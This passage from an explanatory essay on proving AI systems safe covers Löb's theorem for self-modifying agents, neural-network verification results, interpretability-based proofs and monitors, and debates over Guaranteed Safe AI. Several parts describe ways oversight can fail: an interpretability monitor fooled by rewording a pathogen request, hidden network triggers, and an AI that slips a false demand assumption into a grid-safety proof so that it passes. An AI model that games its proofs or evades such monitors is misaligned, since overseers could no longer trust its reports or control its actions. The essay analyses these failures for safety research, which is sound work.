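The 37 per cent figure holds only if the failure rate stays constant and nobody can undo a bad change. If the first change had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the second 0.1 per cent, the third 0.01 per cent and so on, the total risk would be only about 1.1 per cent, however many changes followed, though there would have to be a reason to expect the risk to fall that fast. Because either condition may not hold, MIRI's slogan about Friendly AI, "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work", is stronger than the arithmetic supports.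 A proof also leaves some independent risks, because a hardware fault can corrupt any new version as the computer copies it.

Yampolskiy and Fox had such faults in mind when they set their grand challenge, a safety mechanism that survives thousands of generations of self-improvement. They think a superintelligent system could probably outwit any constraint on its behaviour, so it must have safe and stable goals from the start. They also think the AI itself would help to preserve its goals, because a successor with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. In an example they borrow from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows he would then probably kill some.

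An agent can want to keep its goals and still be unable to tell whether a successor shares them. If one of its goals is mistaken, the agent would protect that goal too.

### Judging a successor smarter than its maker

Soares and Fallenstein expect that people will not design a superintelligence directly. They will design a less capable system that turns itself into one or builds one, so the outcome depends on how well that first system reasons about its successors. They compare verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with verifying an AI general that runs an entire war. The general has far more freedom to come up with strategies nobody expected.

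The parent system can't work out in advance what its successor will do in every situation, for much the same reason that Yampolskiy gave about people and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Like the visitor who accepts a lift to the airport without knowing the route, the parent has to reason about the successor's aims and methods.

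Soares and Fallenstein want the parent to be able to argue roughly as follows: this successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. In formal logic, Martin Löb's 1955 theorem blocks the middle step.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. For any statement p, if T proves "if T proves p, then p is true", then T proves p. The proof of the theorem uses Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

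- Suppose T proves "if T proves p, then p is true". Add "p is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the enlarged system T′. Then T′ proves that T does not prove p.
- If T′ contained a contradiction, assuming "p is false" would lead to a contradiction in T, which would amount to a proof of p in T. T′ can carry out this reasoning. Since it has already proved that T does not prove p, it proves that T′ is consistent.
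- By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T′ is inconsistent.
- Adding "p is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves p.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this in terms of trust. A proof system "trusts itself" about a statement if it can prove that the statement is true whenever the system proves it. This is possible only for statements the system can already prove. A system that trusted itself about every statement, including "0 = 1", would therefore prove that 0 = 1, which no consistent system can do.

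Now suppose that the fire door's computer acts only when it can prove in T that an action is safe. It considers installing a successor that searches for proofs much faster but uses the same T and the same rule. The computer can prove from the successor's code that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it must also prove in T that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this about a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. The computer would therefore have to find the successor's proofs itself before installing it, and would gain nothing from the faster search.

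The obstacle remains even for actions that are plainly dangerous. The computer may have a proof that shutting the door on a patient is unsafe, yet it cannot prove that T has no proof that doing so is safe. The reason is that T cannot prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent T would prove every statement.

### Trust that runs down along the chain

An agent can accept a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can accept a successor using T₄, which can accept one using T₃. After five changes, the agent uses T₀ and can't accept any successor by this argument.

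In practice this limit matters little. A designer could start with the system numbered 10¹⁰⁰, which takes one line to define. A machine that changed itself a billion times a second for a billion billion seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, would use up only 10²⁷ levels. But the scheme does not help two agents working together at the same level, because neither can in general accept the other's proofs. It also requires every successor to use weaker axioms than its parent, even though successors are built to be more capable.

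Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways around this problem. One is an infinite sequence of systems, in which system n contains the axiom "unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, everything that system n + 1 proves is true". A computer can check whether any given number encodes such a proof. As long as n does not, system n can prove that the next system is trustworthy.

However, these systems have a serious defect, because each one also proves that set theory contains a contradiction, a claim almost all mathematicians believe is false. Without such a contradiction, the trust would continue forever, and Gödel's theorem rules out any system that can prove this about its own chain. If set theory is consistent, then so are all the systems in the sequence, and they are still right whenever they prove that a program never does something. They may be wrong about what it eventually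 does. The construction could therefore support a safety property, but not a liveness property.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff report that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but that the underlying puzzles are only partly solved. They extend their model to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and very crudely to uncertain ones. They leave open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to change itself.

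### Weaver's two solutions

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) offers two further solutions. In the simpler one, the successor agent only proves theorems, and the first agent decides what to do. The first agent then only has to accept one judgement at a time, that a particular action is allowed, rather than affirm in advance that every judgement the successor might make is correct. For a single machine that rewrites itself, Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its code it may change.

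This would suit the fire door, because the computer could freely improve its search methods while the part that approves signals stayed the same. But every action has to pass through that approving part, which may be slow and can never improve.

Weaver's other solution replaces truth with a weaker notion called assertibility. A suitable system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the system has no general rule that whatever is assertible is true. A parent may then activate a successor if it can prove that the success of their shared goal is assertible in a suitable sense. It doesn't have to prove that the goal will succeed. The parent and successor can use the same kind of reasoning, but people who want assurance about the door need an independent reason to believe that the assertible statements are true.

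### Work since 2013

The obstacle also affects the standard logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to three common assumptions: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it believes them, and believes every theorem of the logic. If the language can also express sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem. Several widely used logics include further assumptions that, combined with Löb's theorem, make them inconsistent. The paper presents two new logics that avoid the problem while keeping a reasonable account of human-like knowledge and belief. They show that an agent's beliefs about its own reasoning can be coherent, but they do not prove that its successors will be safe.

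Another approach is to give up certainty and assign probabilities to statements. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same paradoxes carry over to early logics of this kind. For example, let S be the sentence "this agent gives S a probability below one half". If the agent knows that it gives S a probability of 0.4, it should be certain that S is true, and if it knows that it gives S a probability of 0.6, it should be certain that S is false. An agent that is slightly unsure of its own probabilities can avoid this contradiction by giving S a probability very close to one half.

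*Formalizing the presumption of independence* presents a more optimistic view of heuristic estimators, hypothetical procedures that would revise their estimates in response to arguments weaker than proofs. Such a procedure might revise its estimate given only the fact that a good argument for some conclusion exists. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this kind of self-trust, but nobody yet understands such procedures well enough to investigate the question properly.

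Demski's 2025 work proves basic tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results, weighted by probability. One assumption is, roughly, that the agent correctly predicts that its later self will make the best choice. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption. If the agent's forecast of its future choice is wrong by a small amount ε, changing itself can look at most ε better than staying the same.

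That limits the error in one decision but does not guarantee that the agent's properties will last. The error must also shrink towards zero as the agent learns, because a fixed error at every step could accumulate over 10,000 changes, as in Yudkowsky's calculation. It must shrink whatever change the agent is considering, since each change affects what the agent will observe.

### Does certification require a system that has stopped changing?

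Gumbau Mezquita proves a limit on checking self-modification from outside the system. A program is safe here if it has the required property. Let Φ be a fixed, computable rule that turns each program into its next version, and suppose that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its status, meaning that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem, which rules out general tests of what programs compute, to the property of keeping the same status under Φ.

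One condition is that P must count a program that never outputs anything as unsafe. "Never harms anyone" does not meet this condition, because such a program harms nobody. But the same proof also works if that program is safe and stays safe.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that, even when we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. This does not follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In it, P is the property of answering every input, and Φ deletes all of a program's answers except the one to input 0. Any program with P loses it under Φ, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for programs known to have P. What no algorithm can decide is which programs have P before the change.

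A different example does support his conclusion. Suppose a fire door's software stores the text of some program M, which it displays on request but never runs. After the next update, the software will run M in the background and, if M ever stops, shut the door on whoever is there. Every such door is safe before the update, but an algorithm that could decide for every M whether the door will stay safe afterward would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So under some update rules, no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will stay safe, and a designer who wants a proof would choose a different rule.

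Gumbau Mezquita also concludes more broadly that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The fire door with a runtime guard is a counterexample, as long as nothing the computer does can alter the guard. The computer may rewrite its software in any way every night, and its behaviour may never stop changing, but the short proof about the guard covers every version.

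He concedes that restricting the changes a system can make to itself can put it outside his theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. That concession greatly weakens the broader conclusion. If "general" means that a system may turn itself into any program, it may turn itself into an unsafe one, and no certificate could remain valid. The guarded door can still change anything except its guard. That is a small restriction for a door, but it would be a larger one for an AI whose guard has to interpret a complicated rule.

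### Changes that come with a proof

A system could instead use a fixed checker that installs a new version only after confirming a proof in T that this version obeys the safety rule and leaves the checker in charge of further changes. If T proves only true statements and the first version obeys the rule, every later version obeys it too. The system can keep changing as long as it finds such proofs.

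Löb's theorem does not prevent engineers from establishing this, because they can reason in a stronger system that assumes T is sound. No version of the AI has to prove that assumption. The checker could accept a faster replacement for itself, given a proof that the replacement will never approve anything the old checker would reject. But it could not move to stronger axioms by proving in T that they are sound, because those axioms would imply that T is consistent. A successor that discovered better mathematics could use it to look for ideas, but would have to justify its changes in T.

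Such an AI would follow a rule about its successors but could not prove that the rule leads to good results. This is enough for an engineer who trusts T, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that approves its successor because it can see that the successor will serve its goals.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system has to stop and wait while a checker examines each new version, or the new version will act for a time without a certificate. He also thinks waiting solves only the problem of delay, since nothing guarantees that the checker will reach a correct verdict on every version. But a sound checker can leave some versions undecided. If it can't confirm a proof within, say, an hour, the old version keeps running and the proof of safety stays valid.

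Another of his theorems concerns chains of AIs in which each supervises the one before it. He argues that a supervisor able to verify a general AI must itself be a general AI that changes, so the last supervisor in any finite chain is never certified. He also argues that a weaker supervisor can always miss something, but his proof of this covers only supervisors that judge a system by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A system can behave well on those inputs and badly on the rest, which is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. His proof does not apply to a checker that reads the system's code and confirms a proof about all inputs.

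MIRI did not expect anyone to verify an entire AGI this way. It suggested that early systems might have several layers, like the robots Fisher and colleagues studied, with only the top layer of control built to allow formal proofs. The lower layers could then change without affecting those proofs, but someone would still have to show that these layers carry out the top layer's decisions.

### Doubts about the problem itself

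When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 paper, some readers doubted that self-modification deserved special treatment. One wrote that any agent that takes in information about the world is constantly modifying itself. Others tried to distinguish changes in a program's memory from changes in its rules. A calculator stores digits and a game of Tetris moves its blocks, but neither rewrites its own instructions. The distinction is hard to make precise, because a fixed program can read its instructions from memory and alter them.

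If we treat a system that learns constantly as one fixed program with changing data, we don't need a theorem about successors, but the safety proof has to cover everything the data could become. The robot proofs did this by allowing any choice among safe movements and letting learning affect only that choice.

One reader thought the important difference was whether an agent reasons about its own future decisions. A designer can build in a rule that gathering information is good, but a more sophisticated agent might gather information because it expects to make better decisions later. The reader thought the second approach was more robust. Such an agent needs some justified confidence in its future self, even if it never rewrites its code.

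Another reader objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on one of them would probably be irrelevant. The reader suggested that one could just as well model self-improvement on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts how it values positions according to which values win more games. Yudkowsky replied that a formal account of an economy that builds another while preserving its basic prices would also be progress. He thought a first model was useful because it lets people state exactly what it cannot do. He compared it to describing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Anyone who understands chess should be able to do that, though it is very far from building Deep Blue.

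He admitted that the paper's model was far from how a realistic AI would work. In ordinary logic, a proved statement stays proved whatever the agent learns later, but a conclusion based on probabilities can fail when new evidence arrives. A successor may therefore have good reason to reject a plan that its parent judged safe. AI systems built since then learn by adjusting huge numbers of numerical weights, and developers do not require a formal proof for each adjustment, so the sceptics were right to doubt the model on that point.

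A statistical guarantee, like a deductive proof, can stop risks from adding up. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee for their pessimistic agent holds for any number of observations because a single bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. It assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, which may be harder to justify than the axioms of arithmetic.

Learning also creates a problem that a proof about code may not cover. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system whose goal is to make diamond, defined by an arrangement of atoms. If the system later adopts a model of the world based on quantum physics, it has to work out what in the new model counts as an atom. The text of the goal hasn't changed, but its effect depends on that translation. Similarly, if further training changes which camera images the fire door's computer classifies as a person, the rule "never shut the door on a person"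 can protect fewer people even though its wording is the same.

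## Applying the method to trained neural networks

Engineers train a fire door's computer to recognise a person in a camera image, rather than writing the rule themselves. They choose the layout of a neural network and a procedure for adjusting its numerical weights, then run the procedure on labelled pictures until the network gets most of them right. The resulting rule depends on all the weights at once, and engineers can't work it out by reading them. Developers build language models in much the same way. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted engineers to check what a system is trying to do. Engineers can do this for a satellite that stores its goals in a list, but a trained network has no such list.

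Once training stops, a neural network is a precise mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. In practice, the network's size limits what they can prove.

### Bounding what a network can output

Suppose the fire door has two distance sensors, whose readings x and y lie between 0 and 1 metre, and a tiny network that computes how far apart the readings are. The network has two ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The first unit receives x − y, the second receives y − x, and the network outputs the sum of their results. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

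Testing pairs of readings can't prove this, because there are infinitely many. A verifier instead calculates bounds on the output that hold for the whole range of readings. Both x − y and y − x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it assumes both units could have large outputs at once, whereas at least one of them outputs 0 for any pair of readings.

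Verifiers can tighten the bound in two ways. One is to bound each unit's output with a straight line instead of a fixed number. For any input z between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output is at most (z + 1)/2. The first unit therefore outputs at most (x − y + 1)/2 and the second at most (y − x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these, x and y cancel, leaving a bound of 1. The other way is to split the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1. If x is less than y, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1. The network's output is at most 1 in both cases.

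In a large network, the straight-line bounds are somewhat loose in every layer, and the looseness accumulates. The verifier then picks a unit whose input might be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and recomputes the bounds for each. It repeats this until every part is proved or time runs out. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ parts, so the worst cases take exponentially long. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample, since finding one immediately disproves the property.

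### What verifiers achieved in 2026

The field has held an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 verifiers. α,β-CROWN won the main track, settling 3,164 of its 3,373 problems (94 per cent). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182.

The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for it. Each property states that the network will still label a single photograph correctly if someone changes certain pixels by a limited amount. Some properties allow a change to one pixel and others to the whole image. For the fire door, a theorem of this kind would show that the network recognises the nurse in one frame despite slight camera noise, but it would not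 cover the next frame, in which she has turned her head. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation supported, points out that real disturbances come from rain, fog or things people put in the scene, and these don't keep the change to each pixel within a set limit.

Other problems in the competition cover a much wider range of situations. ACAS Xu, a variant of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 small networks to choose turns that avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, and the properties to be proved cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some properties took days and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

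One set of problems applies the invariant method to trained networks. A network labels each state of a machine as safe or unsafe. The verifier must show that every state labelled safe meets the safety constraint, and that the machine never moves from a state labelled safe to one labelled unsafe. It must show this for all the machine's states, not just those near some example. Three verifiers settled all 12 cases, with six proofs and six counterexamples. These networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights, while the image classifier has more than 30,000 times as many weights.

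Verifiers can therefore prove something about every situation for a very small network, but only about inputs very close to one example for a large one. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to perform worse. Two of the competition's image classifiers were trained this way, for changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. They label about 57 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify only about 35 per cent.

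The verifiers are large programs with bugs. In the main track, one called NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues aim to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the verifier.

### Why language models are harder

Transformers, the networks behind language models, use more complicated non-linear steps than ReLUs. The competition included two image transformers with only about 70,000 weights each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but this is weak evidence that it is better. The designers had removed any property they could find a counterexample to, so a verifier that wrongly approves networks would rarely be caught. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other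 problems.

There are also a huge number of possible text inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model and look at its outputs may have to try every possible text up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts that are ten words or fragments long. A practical proof has to use the model's internal structure or a set of texts that can be described compactly, such as all texts that fit a certain pattern.

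In one problem set from the competition, a chatbot must recognise when a user is asking whether it is human, however the user phrases the question. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The designers generated paraphrases of many sentences and, for each sentence, drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the lists for all its paraphrases. The verifier must prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Across this task and a similar one about medical questions, the best verifiers proved this for 418 boxes and found a misclassified point in the other 662.

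These results support fewer conclusions about sentences than they seem to. A misclassified point might not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated might fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, although it is by far the larger part of the system.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million and 355 million weights. GPT-2 contains attention heads, components that select which words to draw information from. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would keep attending to the same word if the numbers representing all the words shifted slightly. For shifts of up to 0.0005, they succeeded on all 60 test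 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other.

By their own calibration, shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. For results that span several layers, they estimate one of the errors by sampling and multiply the estimate by a safety factor, so those results are not fully proven.

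Even a verifier that could handle the largest models would need a formal specification of the property to prove. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them. Researchers can write a formula for keeping a label the same when pixels change by at most 1/255, but not for keeping dangerous medical advice out of an answer.

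### Short proofs from understanding the mechanism

Verifying a network without understanding how it works requires considering many possibilities that such an understanding would rule out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs.

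Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. By examining the weights, the researchers found that each model attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number increases by 1, the attention it receives is multiplied by about 3.4, so the largest number usually receives most of the attention.

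The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the number grows rapidly for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 other strategies that use their explanation to different degrees. Each includes a short mathematical proof that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overstates its accuracy, so the result is a guaranteed minimum.

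One strategy relies on the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, assumes the worst order, and uses the results to derive a bound for all other inputs. This takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Running every input would take roughly four million times as many operations. Strategies that rely even more on the explanation need only about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees just 70 per cent. Some of the shortest proofs guarantee almost no accuracy.

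The bounds weaken because the explanation is incomplete. It leaves out small effects in each part of the network that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way. Suppose a hundred parts each contribute an error of up to 0.01. In practice the errors largely cancel and might total around 0.1, but if nobody can explain why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and identify the way they compound as a key obstacle. A large language model has far more parts in which they can build up.

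An accuracy bound is also weaker than the safety properties in earlier proofs. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy allows failure on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the proof has to rule out every failure.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine mathematical operations such as reorderings of five objects. A more complete explanation of these networks gave shorter proofs with tighter bounds, which supports Gross and colleagues' idea of using proofs to measure understanding. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained, with proof, how one layer of a well-studied network does its arithmetic. Earlier researchers had described only what the layer computes.

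For a larger model, researchers often train a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of recognisable features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how, in principle, someone could build a proof from such a description. Errors arise where several features act on the same unit, and the proof must again assume the worst case for these errors.

A complete explanation of a large model now looks unlikely soon. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain. His team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shifted its focus to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on this technique. But the team does not yet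 consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

Trained networks don't come with a list of their beliefs and goals. A readable description of the network could also provide one, if it were accurate. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested the accuracy of such descriptions for five families of openly available language models. In one of their examples, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activates features about pathogens, and a safety auditor who reads them would block the request. After a small change of wording, the main features are about workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

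Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the description of a GPT-2 layer can differ from the layer itself when words are replaced with synonyms. Training the description with verification in mind cut this limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to survive such replacements. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is fragile. Replacing a single word with a synonym changes its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases.

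They also propose covering a whole model with a separate proof for each block of layers. The proofs would join up if each one covered every input its block could receive from the previous block. Current verifiers can't do this even for GPT-2. At one layer the researchers examined, the range of inputs the proof covered was about five times too small.

### Proving the system around the network

Another option is to build a system that is safe whatever the network does, without proving anything about the network. The robot that always leaves room to stop works this way, because its proof holds whichever safe movement the robot makes.

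Electricity grids illustrate the difference between verifying a network and checking its outputs at runtime. One set of problems in the competition involves networks that predict, from the demand for power, how much each generator should produce. The verifier must show that, for every demand within a certain range, the predictions break the grid's limits by no more than a small tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems, but the largest of these networks has only about 680,000 weights. A runtime guard could instead check each proposed setting against the grid's equations before using it, and fall back on a known safe setting if the proposed one breaks a limit. The guard never examines the network, so it works equally well if the network has a trillion weights.

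Dalrymple and colleagues generalised this idea under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. The guarantee applies to an AI together with its surrounding hardware and software. It requires a specification, a world model and a verifier that must establish that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should if possible allow for more than could really happen, just as the robot proofs allowed for people walking in any direction.

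They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI had experts examine ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also hide a trigger in a network, and it would be practically impossible to find without knowing what it is. Successful tests also prove less than people tend to assume. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But by the same arithmetic as for tests of self-modifying systems, 95 per cent confidence in that rate would take about three million miles without a failure, and the result would apply only while road conditions stayed the same.

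Two of Dalrymple's co-authors, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had already made a stronger claim. Their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* argues that no other approach can guarantee control of an AGI, and that advances in AI will soon make this one feasible. They want hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets stated requirements. No AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement, because that is mathematically impossible.

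They also propose using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Only the verified code would run. This avoids the problem of structureless errors, because the code doesn't have to match the network exactly. For Gross and colleagues' task, the code could find the largest of four numbers with only three comparisons, and it would be right every time. The proposal is much less convincing for recognising a person in a doorway or holding a conversation. Nobody knows whether such skills can be written as code short and clear enough to verify, and Lindsey's report suggests that extracting them will be hard.

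Tegmark and Omohundro are right that intelligence doesn't help prove a false theorem, but a very intelligent system might be good at finding situations that break a true theorem's assumptions. Their claim that proof is the "only path" therefore depends on whether people can write assumptions that hold.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification can't prove AI systems safe against the threats people worry about most. Formal verification works by deduction from a complete set of rules, which exists for computer programs but not for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with complete rules, a proof would also require accurate data about the current state of the world. For example, proving that a new molecule will not start an epidemic would require predicting what it does inside human bodies, which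 no existing model can do reliably.

Defenders can reply that a world model only needs limits that reality stays within, not a complete description. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the example of American bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of them collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. The engineers did this without modelling every atom of steel. They estimated the greatest load a bridge would carry and the minimum strength of its materials, and left a margin between the two.

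The reply works where people know what the limits are. Bridge engineers could test steel in a laboratory and learn from each collapse. For the effects of a new molecule or a persuasive message, nobody knows how large a safety margin should be, and people may not survive enough failures to find out. Defenders can then choose a narrower specification, such as the one requiring that a DNA synthesiser cannot make any pathogen on a list. Proving this needs no model of the human body, but the proof does not cover dangerous pathogens missing from the list, which is the case Dickson has in mind.

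Narrow specifications may still be valuable. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in government, industry and research to rank ways of improving AI security. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. One suggested use is to prevent an AI from sending data out of a system without permission. Engineers can define such a transfer by the signals on a network cable, without modelling biology or society.

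Dickson's second objection is that advocates present estimates as guarantees. He argues that if the world model is a rough approximation or gives only probabilities, the result is an estimate, and calling it a guarantee makes people overconfident. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition gives him some support, because it doesn't always require a formal proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. When neither is available, it allows an estimate of that limit that would become correct with unlimited computing time. After any finite amount of computing, such an estimate could be far too low.

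The best reply to Dickson is that every engineering guarantee depends on a model, and a proof at least requires people to write the model down. Critics can then attack each assumption, which is harder with a general claim that a system passed its tests. This reply works for proofs and for reliable upper limits, provided that people always state the assumptions with the result. It doesn't justify calling an estimate a "guarantee" when its margin of error is unknown.

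Dickson also points out that a proof about a physical device depends on someone confirming that the device matches the description in the proof, and continuing to confirm it, because people can alter hardware. Anyone can check a proof that a DNA synthesiser's software refuses certain sequences, but only an inspector with access to the machine can tell whether it runs that software.

Whether scientists can build good enough world models is partly a practical question, and the British government has paid for research on it. At the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, Dalrymple (2023) set out the case for combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. ARIA then set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop a "gatekeeper" that would check the actions of other AI systems. In August 2026 ARIA moved this area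 of research into a broader one, Trust Everything, Everywhere. It kept the area's full remit and did not change any active funding, so the move is not evidence for or against the approach.

### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the amount of work that proofs require was reason enough to doubt the whole approach. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Jilk had this kind of effort in mind when he objected that developers would have to redo the proof each time they changed an AI's design.

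AI is now reducing the work this takes. Ladner and Althoff had AI write out their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter whether the AI understood the proof or can be trusted.

AI can write verifiers too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI system that writes software, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164, and gave no incorrect answers in the main track. But a program can still have bugs after a good record on 3,373 problems, which is another reason to want verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check.

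Finding the right invariant used to require an expert, as it did in the robot proofs. In *ConVer* (2026), language models propose a contract for each part of a program, stating what that part needs and what it guarantees. Verification software then checks the result. On 24 difficult programs, this raised the success rate from 42 to 62 per cent. On another 11, the best model succeeded with seven, and the remaining four needed complicated invariants that none of the models found. The models were small and far weaker than the best available in late 2026. The more capable ones did better on the 24 difficult programs, so these limits may not last long.

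If proofs come to take almost no effort to produce, developers can prove a system again after every change, which answers Jilk's point about labour. They can also use more detailed world models and take fewer shortcuts, such as treating every curve in a robot's path as a possible straight line.

However, a proof that takes no effort to produce is just as vulnerable to a mistake in the specification or the world model as one that took 20 person-years. A checker can compare each step of the reasoning with fixed rules, but it can't verify that the specification matches what people want, because it has no other statement of their wishes to compare it with. Checking the world model against reality takes measurements.

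AI can help people find some of these mistakes. Suppose the specification for a power grid is that no line ever carries more than its limit. An AI could quickly prove that a controller which shuts down every power station meets this specification, and the operators would see that they had left something out. This depends on the operators recognising the result as a problem, and they might not if the flaw were subtler or if they didn't understand the controller's effects.

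Proofs that are easy to produce also create a new risk if the AI that writes them is allowed to choose the assumptions. Suppose the operators ask an AI to prove that its plan for the grid never overloads a line. The AI might assume that demand never exceeds 800 megawatts. The proof could then be short and correct, and Lean would accept it. The operators would discover the false assumption only if somebody read it and remembered that demand had reached 950 megawatts the previous January.

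## Judging a finished proof

A company selling an AI system with a safety proof is likely to advertise the conclusion and leave the assumptions to an appendix. Suppose a firm offers care homes an assistant that "provably never harms anyone". The assistant is a language model that answers the staff's questions, keeps track of prescriptions and tells a locked cabinet which tablets to release for each resident. A buyer can test the claim by asking six questions:

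1. What exactly is the property?
2. Is it about the system's aims, its actions or their outcomes?
3. Which environments does the proof assume?
4. Does the system in the proof match the one that is running?
5. What happens when the system changes?
6. Who or what checked the proof?

The checking comes last because a flawless proof of the wrong theorem is no use to the care home.

### What the theorem covers

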